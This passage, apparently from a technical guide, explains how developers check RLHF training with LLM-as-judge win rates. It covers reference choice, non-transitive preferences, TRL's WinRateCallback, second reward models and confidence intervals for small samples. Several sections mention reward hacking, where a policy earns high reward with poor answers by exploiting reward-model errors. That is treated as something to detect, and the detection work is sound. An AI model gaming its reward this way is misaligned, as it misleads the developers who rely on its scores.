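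A reference that is too strong causes the same problem at win rates near 0%. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on a benchmark of 750 prompts. They compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairings and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The strongest and weakest models made the worst references. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better.

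The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the best reference to the worst lowered the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When the five judges compared every pair of models, the correlations of the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

These 22 models varied much more than the checkpoints of one training run do, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues make an exception for cases with a natural baseline. The starting model is a natural baseline for testing whether RLHF has helped at all. Win rates against it also begin at about 50%, where they are most sensitive. Once the policy wins nearly every comparison, a later checkpoint is a more informative reference, although the new win rates won't be comparable with the old ones. Comparing a few checkpoints against both references at least shows how the two sets of win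 rates relate.

### Non-transitive preferences

Comparing two checkpoints through a shared reference assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A should beat B. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts how often. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 78% of the time. The earlier estimate that Hugging Face's checkpoint might beat its starting model 79% of the time depends on the same assumption.

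Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's preferences are transitive, using 20 models and the prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models with a fixed baseline. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If the preferences were transitive, GPT-4 Turbo would also have had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 0.72.

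A consistent judge could produce that difference. Suppose GPT-4o trails Claude 3 Opus by 0.5 points on half the prompts and leads by 4 on the rest, which gives it a win rate of 68%. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo is 0.4 points better than GPT-4o on the first half and 0.4 points worse on the second. GPT-4 Turbo then ties GPT-4o at 50% and beats Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time. A judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model on every prompt would produce all three figures, because averages of Bradley-Terry probabilities across prompts may not fit the model.

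The results on individual prompts are better evidence of inconsistency. Across four trios of models, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of prompts. This happened most often when all three models were closely matched, as neighbouring checkpoints usually are. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences did so on 21% to 23% of prompts. A tendency to favour an answer for its position was part of the cause, but some violations remained on prompts where swapping the order did not change GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.

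The rankings depended on the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of them kept the same rank. Near-ties probably account for some of this, since a tiny change can swap two adjacent models. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates when the judge saw each pair in both orders. This suggests that a shared reference is safer for telling apart models that differ a lot. For a close decision between two checkpoints, it's better to have the judge compare them directly.

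### Honest disagreement and error

If the reward model and the judge still disagree about the same pairs, one may be wrong, or they may be applying different standards. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, but that a reward model often reflects one organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Labellers following those policies might prefer a polite refusal that a judge told to pick the more helpful answer would count as a loss, and both would be following their instructions correctly.

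The wording of a judge's instructions can greatly affect how lenient it is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, though accuracy rarely changed much. Some of that effect should cancel in a pairwise comparison, because a strict judge is strict with both answers.

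The average score and the win rate can also reflect different people's preferences. A reward model might learn from the general public while a judge's instructions describe what a specialist would want. Pooling people's preferences can even create a cycle. Suppose one third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues point out that such cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. A judge that compares pairs can reproduce the cycle, but a reward model that gives each answer one number cannot.

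Adding a second model judge won't necessarily show which judgment is right, because both judges can make the same mistake. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were attributable to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among human raters, but the models matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time.

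An easy first step is to rerun the judge with the labellers' guidelines. If the disagreement disappears, the difference in instructions caused it. If it remains, people from the intended audience can compare some of the disputed pairs without seeing either verdict. Whichever of the judge and the reward model they disagree with is probably wrong, though an error in the reward model doesn't mean the policy has learned to exploit it. If novices prefer one answer and experts the other, the developer has to decide whose preferences θ should represent.

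## How the check is run during training

During training, the check has to save the individual answers, scores and verdicts so that a developer can trace disagreements between the reward model and the judge. Its design also has to stay the same throughout, so that a change in the win rate reflects a change in the policy.

### The evaluation loop

Developers carry out the first two steps before training starts and repeat the other four at each evaluation step, for example every 100 updates.

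1. Set aside prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model trains on.
2. Generate the reference's answer to each prompt once, and save it with the sampling settings.
3. Have the current policy answer every prompt, using the same settings each time.
4. Show the judge each prompt with both answers, either once in random order or twice with the order swapped.
5. Translate each verdict into a win, tie or loss for the policy. Retry any that fail, and count those that fail again.
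6. Log the win rate beside the reward score, KL divergence and average answer length, and save the answers and verdicts.

Saving the reference's answers takes less computation, since twenty checkpoints on 200 prompts then need 200 reference answers instead of 4,000. It also means that every checkpoint is compared with the same answers. If one of those answers is unusually bad, every checkpoint benefits equally, so it affects the level of the win rate more than its trend.

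The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length. If the limit is 300 tokens and the policy's answers grow to 350, the judge will receive answers cut off mid-sentence. The win rate may then fall even if the full answers are better.

Judges may favour an answer because of its position, so step 4 varies the order. Randomising the order takes one call per prompt and removes the effect on average. Using both orders takes two calls but also shows which verdicts depend on the order. Microsoft's manual page *Grader* describes a tool that compares a new version of a system with a baseline. The tool runs each comparison in both orders, then checks whether the two verdicts are consistent.

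Suppose the policy wins in both orders on 45 of 100 prompts, loses in both on 35, and wins in only one order on 20. Counting the 20 split verdicts as ties gives a win rate of (45 + 10) / 100, or 55%. Averaging all 200 verdicts gives the same figure. The splits are still worth logging separately, because they show how often the judge's verdict changed when the order was swapped.

Some comparisons produce no usable verdict because the judge's output doesn't follow the required format. Microsoft's tool reminds the judge of the format up to twice. If 200 comparisons produce 110 wins, 80 losses and 10 failures, the win rate is 57.9% without the failures and 55% with them counted as losses. Leaving out a few random failures does little harm. But failures may become more common as the policy's answers get longer or stranger, which is when the check matters most, so a rising failure count deserves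 attention.

### WinRateCallback in Hugging Face's TRL

Hugging Face's TRL library includes a ready-made version of this loop called WinRateCallback, which is code that the training program runs at each evaluation step. By default, it uses every prompt in the evaluation dataset, shuffles the order of the answers, and logs the result as "eval_win_rate", according to Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback*. Developers can set a smaller number of prompts.

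The opponent is the trainer's reference model or, if there isn't one, the initial policy. These are often the same model, in which case the win rate should start near 50%. With a different reference model, the win rate could start anywhere, so it helps to run the check once before training.

TRL's pairwise judges cannot report a tie. Hugging Face's *Judges* lists three outputs: 0 if the first answer is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if judging failed. Early in training, the policy and the reference may write almost identical answers, but the judge must still pick one. If it always picks the first in such cases, shuffling the order of the answers lets the policy win about half of them instead of all or none.

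An optional soft judge returns the probability that the first answer is better. Suppose it gives the policy's answers probabilities of 55%, 55%, 55% and 10% on four prompts. The policy is favoured on three of the four, so its win rate is 75%, but its average probability is 44%. A developer therefore needs to know which of the two measures a chart shows. The average also depends on a temperature setting in PairRM, a small ranking model that TRL offers as a judge. Raising that temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a probability of 88% to 73% but doesn't change which answer is favoured.

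By default, TRL's judge for OpenAI models uses a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, and allows at most 1,000 requests. If the whole run uses one judge object, evaluations of 200 prompts each will reach that limit after five rounds. If later verdicts come back as failures and the code counts them as losses, the win rate would drop to zero even though the policy hadn't changed.

The callback has also moved within the library. An older edition of Hugging Face's documentation listed WinRateCallback among the ordinary callbacks, but *Callbacks* now omits it, and the current example code imports it from trl.experimental. The judges moved there with version 1.0, which Hugging Face announced in March 2026 in *TRL v1.0*. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything in trl.experimental may change or disappear in any release without notice, and advises against relying on it in production.

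A developer can still use WinRateCallback by keeping the same TRL version for the whole run. Upgrading during the run could change how the code shuffles answers or handles failures, so the win rates before and after might not be comparable. Writing a separate version of the loop also isn't much work. TRL's ordinary callbacks still include one that logs the policy's answers, so the developer can easily read some of them alongside the win rates.

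### Sample sizes and designs in published work

Published checks are often small. The comparison of Q-learning with PPO described earlier used only 32 pairs of answers per setting. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used 100 prompts to test helpfulness and 100 red-team prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers. It makes sense to separate the two sets because a policy can become more helpful by answering requests that it ought to refuse, and a combined win rate could hide this. However, separating them means that each win rate is based on only 100 prompts.

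Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, used 300 prompts to check for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward with poor answers. Their method uses a modified reward to steer a fixed model as it writes, instead of training the policy, but it can still exploit a reward model's errors. With GPT-4 as judge, they report average "win-tie rates" above 66% against every baseline.

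A win-tie rate adds wins and ties together, so it can't be compared with 50%. Since the usual win rate counts a tie as half a win, the conversion is

win rate = win-tie rate − ½ × tie rate

A reader needs the tie rate to know whether a win-tie rate of 66% means the method is ahead. Without it, the reader knows only that the method loses about a third of the time or less. If there are no ties, the method wins 66% of comparisons. If 32% are ties, it wins 34% and loses 34%, so the two models are even. If half are ties, it wins 16% and loses 34%, which is a win rate of 41% when each tie counts as half a win. Two equally good models would each have a win-tie rate of 50% plus half the tie rate.

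In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO and with GOPO, a variant that uses only the order of the reward model's scores, not their size. With eight answers to a prompt, the best gets +2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. A judge then compared the two methods' checkpoints from the same training step. GOPO had the higher win rate at every step on Reddit summaries and at most steps on a set of chat prompts.

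That design shows which method is ahead after the same number of steps, but not whether either policy is improving, because GOPO could win every comparison while both got worse. The two policies may also have moved different distances from the starting model by the same step. Choi and colleagues calculate that the random part of GOPO's updates has a larger average squared size than GRPO's, about 1.7 times as large with eight answers per prompt, and argue that this makes KL divergence rise faster.

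Another comparison helps separate speed from quality. It pairs the final GRPO checkpoint with the first GOPO checkpoint to match its reward score on held-out prompts. GOPO's win rate was 52% in all three setups shown. The two policies were close to even once their reward scores matched, so most of GOPO's advantage at matched steps may come from reaching a similar level sooner. That would still be useful, since it saves computation.

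### Choosing the opponent

The starting model is the natural opponent for testing whether RLHF has helped at all, but win rates near 100% can hide a later decline. If one checkpoint wins 95% of comparisons with the starting model and a later one wins 93%, the drop looks small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with the same lead on every prompt, the later checkpoint would win only 41% of direct comparisons with the earlier one, which makes the decline much easier to notice.

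Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one tests whether the latest stretch of training helped. This detects large, sudden changes well but gradual ones poorly. If each of ten checkpoints beats its predecessor 52% of the time, the last should beat the starting model about 69% of the time under the same assumptions, but a small sample can't reliably distinguish 52% from 50% at each step. Adding up the steps to estimate the total improvement is also unreliable, because the errors accumulate and a judge's preferences may not be transitive. An older checkpoint, such as the best one so far, is a better opponent for detecting a slow decline.

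Comparing the policy with a fixed outside model, such as a competitor's, shows how it performs against an alternative that users could choose. It also gives several training runs a common opponent. The win rate may not start at 50%, so the chart should include the starting model's win rate. A rise from 30% to 45% is an improvement even though the policy still loses most comparisons. A company that hosts the outside model may update or withdraw it, which is another reason to save the model's answers in advance.

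A policy's win rates against these opponents can differ without contradicting one another. A policy might beat its starting model 80% of the time, lose narrowly to the previous checkpoint, and beat an outside model 40% of the time. Training would then have improved the policy overall, but the latest stretch may have made it worse, and the outside model would still be better. The starting model is a reasonable default opponent for routine monitoring, supplemented by a direct comparison between checkpoints whenever the curve flattens or the developer has to choose which to keep.

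### A second reward model as a cheaper check

A developer can also score the policy's answers with a second reward model that plays no part in training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and scored its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model's scores later fell behind the first's.

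Meta used a variation of this check for its Llama 2 models, described in a 2023 report. It added a more general reward model, trained on open-source preference data, to detect any divergence between its own reward models' scores and human preferences. Meta reported seeing no divergence and suggested that repeatedly updating its reward models may have helped prevent it.

Using different data matters because it gives the second model different accidental errors. Scoring new prompts with the original reward model is a weaker check. GOPO's charts show reward scores on both training and validation prompts, which can reveal whether a policy has learned something that helps only on the training prompts. But if the reward model overrates confident answers, it will overrate them on both sets.

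A second reward model takes little enough compute to run on thousands of prompts at every evaluation, since it needs only one pass over each answer. TRL's WeaveCallback supports this by accepting any function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Hugging Face lists it among the ordinary callbacks, so it is better supported than WinRateCallback.

The two reward models' average scores may be on different scales, so a better comparison is how often each scores the policy's answer above the reference's. Suppose all the win rates start at 50%. Later the policy's answers win 78% of the time under the training reward model, 64% under the second reward model, and 52% under the judge. The gap between the two reward models suggests that part of the apparent gain depends on errors specific to the training reward model. The gap between the second reward model and the judge could come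 from errors shared by both reward models, from different standards, or from errors by the judge.

The second reward model should usually show a smaller gain than the first, even when the answers are improving, because training selects answers that the first model happens to overrate. A fall in the second model's win rate is better evidence of overoptimisation than a gap between the two models.

How much a judge adds depends on how often it would disagree with the second reward model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and compared their average preferences with human labels and GPT-4's verdicts. On the 500 validation pairs where the reward models most strongly supported the human label, GPT-4 agreed with the label 96% of the time. On the 500 where they most strongly opposed it, GPT-4 agreed with the label only 16% of the time, so it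 usually agreed with the reward models. Where they had almost no preference, GPT-4 agreed with the label 54% of the time, little better than chance.

On ordinary pairs with a clear favourite, GPT-4 often duplicated what the reward models showed. That may not hold late in training, when the policy's answers can be unfamiliar to both reward models. The two may then make the same errors, as members of an ensemble can, especially if the same labellers supplied their data. A judge that learned from other data and follows written instructions is less likely to share those errors, although it makes its own. Splitting the data between two reward models also leaves less for the one that trains the policy. A practical arrangement is to run the second reward model often and the judge less often, with an extra judge check if the two reward models start to diverge.

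### Reading the numbers together

Answer length belongs on the same chart because both reward models and judges may favour longer answers. Suppose a policy has a win rate of 62% on 200 prompts, with 70% on the 120 where its answer is clearly longer than the reference's and 50% on the 80 where the two are about equally long. Its whole lead then comes from the prompts with longer answers. The judge may be rewarding padding, but the longer answers may also contain more useful detail, or the policy may have improved on those prompts for another reason. People would have to compare some of the pairs to find out.

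The table uses the unpenalised reward score and assumes that the prompts, reference and judge have stayed the same.

| Reward score | Judged win rate | Candidate causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The answers are better, or the policy is exploiting an error that the reward model and judge share. | Check answer length, then have people compare a random sample of the pairs without seeing the verdicts. |
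| Up | Flat | The sample is too small to show the change, the gains are on a few prompts, the reference is too weak or too strong, or overoptimisation is beginning. | Compute the mean score gap and the reward model's win rate on the same pairs. Then compare the checkpoint directly with an earlier one on more prompts. |
| Up | Down | The policy is overoptimised, the judge and the labellers apply different standards, failed or truncated answers count as losses, or the fall is chance. | Check for failures and truncation, then repeat the comparison on new prompts. If the fall remains, have people compare the checkpoint with the best earlier one. |
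| Up | Up only where answers are longer | The extra length is useful, or the reward model and judge both favour length for its own sake. | Compare pairs of similar length, then have people judge pairs in which the policy's answer is much longer. |

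## What a small sample can and cannot detect

A win rate of 55% may mean that the policy is better than the reference, or that the sample happens to contain prompts that suit it. The long-run win rate, W, is the share of prompts on which the judge would prefer the policy if it could compare the two on an unlimited supply of prompts like those in the evaluation set. The observed win rate, w, estimates W from only n prompts, so the two usually differ. If the judge wrongly favours long answers, that bias affects W too, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of W without removing the bias.

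### The margin of error

Score each win as 1 and each loss as 0, leaving ties aside for now. The average verdict is then W. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average square is also W, and the variance of one verdict is W − W², or W(1 − W). Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between w and W, is the square root of the result, with w standing in for the unknown W:

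SE = √(w(1 − w) / n)

In a reasonably large sample, w ± 1.96 × SE is a 95% confidence interval for W. If a developer repeated the check many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain W.

| Prompts | Half-width at w = 50% | Half-width at w = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
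| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. The comparison of Q-learning with PPO described earlier used 32 pairs of answers, so the interval around a 50% win rate extends 17 points in each direction. Any win rate from 33% to 67% on a sample that small is compatible with an even match.

Ties narrow the interval a little. If each tie counts as half a win, the variance of one verdict is w(1 − w) − t/4, where t is the tie rate. For an even match on 100 prompts with 20% ties, the half-width falls from 9.8 points to 8.8. Using the win-or-loss formula makes the interval slightly too wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out the same mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied that formula to scores that could be fractions.

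A bigger problem appears near 0% and 100%. If the policy wins 50 comparisons out of 50, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 50 prompts had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate value of W would imply. It contains every W that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of w. Solving for the two ends gives

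(w + z²/2n ± z√(w(1 − w)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With 55 wins in 100, the Wilson interval is (0.569 ± 0.099) / 1.038, or about 45% to 64%. The policy could be slightly worse than the reference or beat it nearly two times in three. The simpler formula gives almost the same range, 45% to 65%. With 50 wins in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the simpler formula's range of 100% to 100%.

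### How many prompts a difference takes

Developers can also work backwards from the difference they want to notice. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when W is really 50%. To count as different from 50%, w has to clear a threshold 1.96 × 0.5/√n above it. For w to clear the threshold 80% of the time, W must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives

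n = ((0.98 + 0.84√(W(1 − W))) / (W − 0.5))²

Detecting a W of 70% takes about 47 prompts, a W of 60% about 194, and a W of 55% about 780. Choi and colleagues report a W of 52% for GOPO at matched reward scores, which would take about 4,900 prompts to detect.

The next table gives the approximate chance in one comparison of detecting that a win rate differs from 50%. Checking the same run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm.

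| Prompts | W = 45% or 55% | W = 40% or 60% | W = 30% or 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 29% | 83% |
| 100 | 17% | 52% | 99% |
| 200 | 29% | 81% | over 99% |
| 500 | 61% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

A small sample can detect a collapse in the win rate but will usually miss a slow drift. If a policy that used to match the reference now wins only 30% of the time, a check on fifty prompts will usually detect the drop. If it wins 45% of the time, the check will miss the decline about nine times in ten. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large a change remains possible.

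Small samples also exaggerate the differences they do find. On 50 prompts, a policy needs at least 32 wins, or 64%, to show a significant lead. If its true win rate W is 55%, any significant lead will measure at least 14 points above 50%, when the true lead is 5.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If 2% of a policy's answers are terrible, a sample of 50 answers, one per prompt, will include none of them 36% of the time. Even when they appear, they barely change the win rate. Finding none in 100 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%, by the Wilson formula.

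### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

Suppose an earlier checkpoint beats the reference on 120 of 200 prompts and a later one beats it on 104 of the same 200, so the win rate drops from 60% to 52%. The Wilson intervals are 53% to 67% and 45% to 59%. Their overlap alone doesn't show that the drop could easily be chance.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is the wrong way to test for a difference between two win rates, even when they come from separate samples. If both win rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors. A gap of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level, because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once.

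Looking for overlap also ignores the fact that both checkpoints answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy wins against the reference for any checkpoint, and others are nearly hopeless. A sample with many easy prompts raises both win rates together, which leaves the gap between them largely unaffected. The verdicts on the 200 prompts might look like this:

| | Later checkpoint wins | Later checkpoint loses |
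|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint wins | 94 | 26 |
| Earlier checkpoint loses | 10 | 70 |

On 164 prompts the two checkpoints got the same verdict, so those prompts don't help to separate them. The other 36 are discordant, meaning that only one checkpoint beat the reference. If the checkpoints were equally good, the discordant prompts should split about 18 to 18. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is:

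z = (26 − 10) / √(26 + 10) = 2.67

If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time (p = 0.008). A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as independent samples would give p = 0.11, so the developer might keep training.

Miller expresses the gain from pairing through the correlation, ρ, between the two checkpoints' verdicts:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

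In the example, ρ is 0.65, which reduces the standard error of the eight-point drop from 4.9 points to 2.9. Pairing requires only that the developer has saved the verdict for each prompt.

A plan for a paired comparison needs a guess at d, the share of prompts that will be discordant. The number of prompts for 80% power to detect a difference of δ is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Slow drift is easier to detect against an older checkpoint than against the previous one. Suppose the win rate against the reference falls by one point from each checkpoint to the next. If 10% of prompts are discordant between neighbouring checkpoints, the formula gives a sample size of nearly 8,000 prompts to detect one of those drops. Between the first checkpoint and the tenth, the win rate falls by nine points and perhaps 25% of prompts are discordant, so detecting the drop takes about 230 prompts.

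Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tested sample-size calculations on three pairs of language models with accuracy gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, he calculated how many questions would be needed to detect the gap 80% of the time, drew 1,000 random samples of that size from the benchmark results, and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the gap in 79.6% to 82.7% of samples. With 20% fewer questions, it detected the gap about 70% of the time.

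That is good evidence that the arithmetic works when the inputs are right. But Kotawala took the gap and the correlation from the full results, and a developer planning a check has to guess them. He also used questions with right and wrong answers rather than a judge's preferences.

In his wider set of 40 comparisons between five open models, seven had gaps of two points or less. None of those seven had enough questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the observed size, although each used between 1,172 and 10,042.

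On the same 40 comparisons, the paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula also assumes paired data. Several popular power calculators return the size of one of two separate groups, and users may then multiply it by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

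The judge can also compare the two checkpoints' answers directly, which leaves a single win rate to test against 50%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds with the same lead on every prompt, a checkpoint that beats the reference 60% of the time should beat one that does so 52% of the time in about 58% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 300 prompts. It takes about 600 if each checkpoint is compared with the reference instead, because under these assumptions the two checkpoints' verdicts are uncorrelated and pairing them by prompt doesn't help. When prompts differ a lot in difficulty, pairing closes some or all of that gap.

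### Prompts, answers, judges and seeds

A different set of prompts or a new set of answers from the policy to the same prompts would change the win rate. The judge may also give a different verdict on the same pair of answers if it samples its output. Retraining with a different random seed would produce a different policy.

Miller separates the first two of these sources. Let x be the policy's chance of winning on a given prompt, averaged over all the answers it might write. Let Var(x) be the variance of that chance between prompts, and let A be the average variance between answers to the same prompt. If the policy answers each of n prompts K times, then

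variance of w = (Var(x) + A/K) / n

Adding prompts reduces both terms of the variance, while adding answers per prompt reduces only the second. For a fixed total of nK comparisons, the variance is (K × Var(x) + A) / (nK), so it is smallest with one answer per prompt.

Miller's example supposes that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and A 1/6. The half-widths for several ways of using a budget are then:

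| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Comparisons | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 5.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 4.9 points |

Unlimited answers to the same 100 prompts would only reduce the half-width to 5.7 points, the same as 300 prompts with one answer each. Extra answers are still useful when good prompts are scarce. In another of Miller's examples, comparing two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

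Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent observations, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. If a developer collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts and treats them as 1,000 independent verdicts, the half-width of the confidence interval appears to be 3.1 points, but under the same assumptions it is really 6.2. The developer can correct this by averaging the verdicts for each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. Verdicts from judging a pair in both orders also need to be averaged, so 64 queries on 32 pairs of answers count as a sample of 32.

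Different prompts can also overlap if they come from one conversation, follow one template or are translations of one another. The standard error should then be calculated with each group as a unit. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Judge randomness adds to the variance within each prompt, and a developer can reduce it by averaging several verdicts on the same pair. Collecting a new answer with each verdict usually helps more, because it also averages over the variation between the policy's answers. Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to reduce noise. Suppose the policy's chance of winning is spread evenly across prompts, and each prompt is simply won or lost, as in a true-or-false test. A policy that always gives its likeliest answer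 then wins every prompt where that chance was above one half and loses the rest. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now lies between prompts, where repeated answers can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also change the win rate itself.

Variation between training seeds matters when the claim is about a method. A developer deciding whether to keep a particular checkpoint can ignore it, since users will get that checkpoint. Suppose three runs of a new method, differing only in their seeds, produce policies with long-run win rates of 54%, 60% and 63% against a standard baseline. The average is 59%, and the 95% interval for the method's average over all seeds is about 48% to 70%. Judging more prompts wouldn't narrow that interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only three runs.

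### Intervals for fewer than 100 prompts

The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages follow a normal distribution in large samples but not in small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions for models with true accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, 92.5% of the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

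The shortfall is smaller when the two models are evenly matched. With a true win rate of 50% and 100 prompts, the simple interval and the Wilson interval each contain the true rate 94.3% of the time. The choice between them matters more when the policy wins almost every comparison, as it may against its starting model late in training.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider range of methods for samples below 100 and built the best into a Python package called evalstats. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion and the Bonett-Price interval for the difference between two sets of paired win-or-loss results. The Bonett-Price method adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of prompts, then applies the usual formula. In the checkpoint example, the resulting interval for the drop in win rate is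 2 to 14 points.

Arawjo warns strongly against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of their averages. A sample with no losses can never produce a new sample with one, so the method underestimates uncertainty at the extremes. His simulations found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere. This table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for pass-or-fail results:

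| Interval | Simulated data, N = 15 | Simulated data, N = 100 | Real benchmarks, N = 15 | Real benchmarks, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate, bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Single rate, Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Paired difference, bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Paired difference, Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

The bootstrap does much better on real benchmark results, reaching its target coverage by N = 100. The simulated data are a harsh test, since seven of the 12 pass rates used for single proportions were at most 10% or at least 90%. Still, Wilson and Bonett-Price work in both settings and take no more effort. Bonett-Price is somewhat cautious, detecting real differences 20% of the time in the simulations, compared with 24% for a Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues whose worst-case coverage was slightly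 lower.

The package reports no statistics below N = 15. Arawjo says he based this cutoff only loosely on his simulations, but following it loses little information, because the confidence interval for an even match on 15 prompts extends 25 points on either side of 50%. He also leaves win rates to future work. His results should apply to win rates without ties, which have the same statistical form as pass rates, but counting ties as half a win adds a third possible score that his pass-or-fail simulations don't include.

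These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Miller uses the simple formula and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases, but most of his examples have thousands of questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. Kotawala found that a paired bootstrap had a false-alarm rate within one percentage point of the intended 5% in simulations with 500 questions. With several hundred prompts and a win rate well away from 0% and 100%, the methods give similar answers. With fewer than 100 prompts, Wilson and Bonett-Price are safer.

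### Prompts unlike those users send

All these intervals assume that the evaluation prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter. Miller makes this assumption explicit by treating a benchmark's questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. If a developer writes the prompts by hand or takes them from an old dataset, the interval applies to prompts chosen that way, which may differ greatly from what users send.

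Suppose 160 of 200 evaluation prompts are short factual questions, on which the policy wins 62% of the time, and the other 40 are long coding requests, on which it wins 40%. The overall win rate is 57.6%, with a half-width of about 7 points. If users send equal numbers of each, the relevant win rate is 51%. Expanding the set to 10,000 prompts in the original proportions would shrink the half-width to one point, but the estimate would stay near 57.6%.

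If the developer knows the real mix, reweighting the two win rates fixes this, but the half-width grows to 8.5 points because half the weight now rests on only 40 prompts. Reweighting can't help with kinds of requests that are missing from the evaluation set.

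## Repeated checks, stopping and choosing a checkpoint

A developer who checks a policy twenty times in one training run has twenty chances to mistake noise for a decline. If they then keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate, they will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance.

### False alarms over a whole run

Suppose that every checkpoint is exactly as good as the reference, and that the developer tests each win rate against 50% at the 5% level. If each of the twenty tests uses fresh prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

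1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If only a win rate below 50% counts as an alarm, each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the whole run has a 40% chance of at least one.

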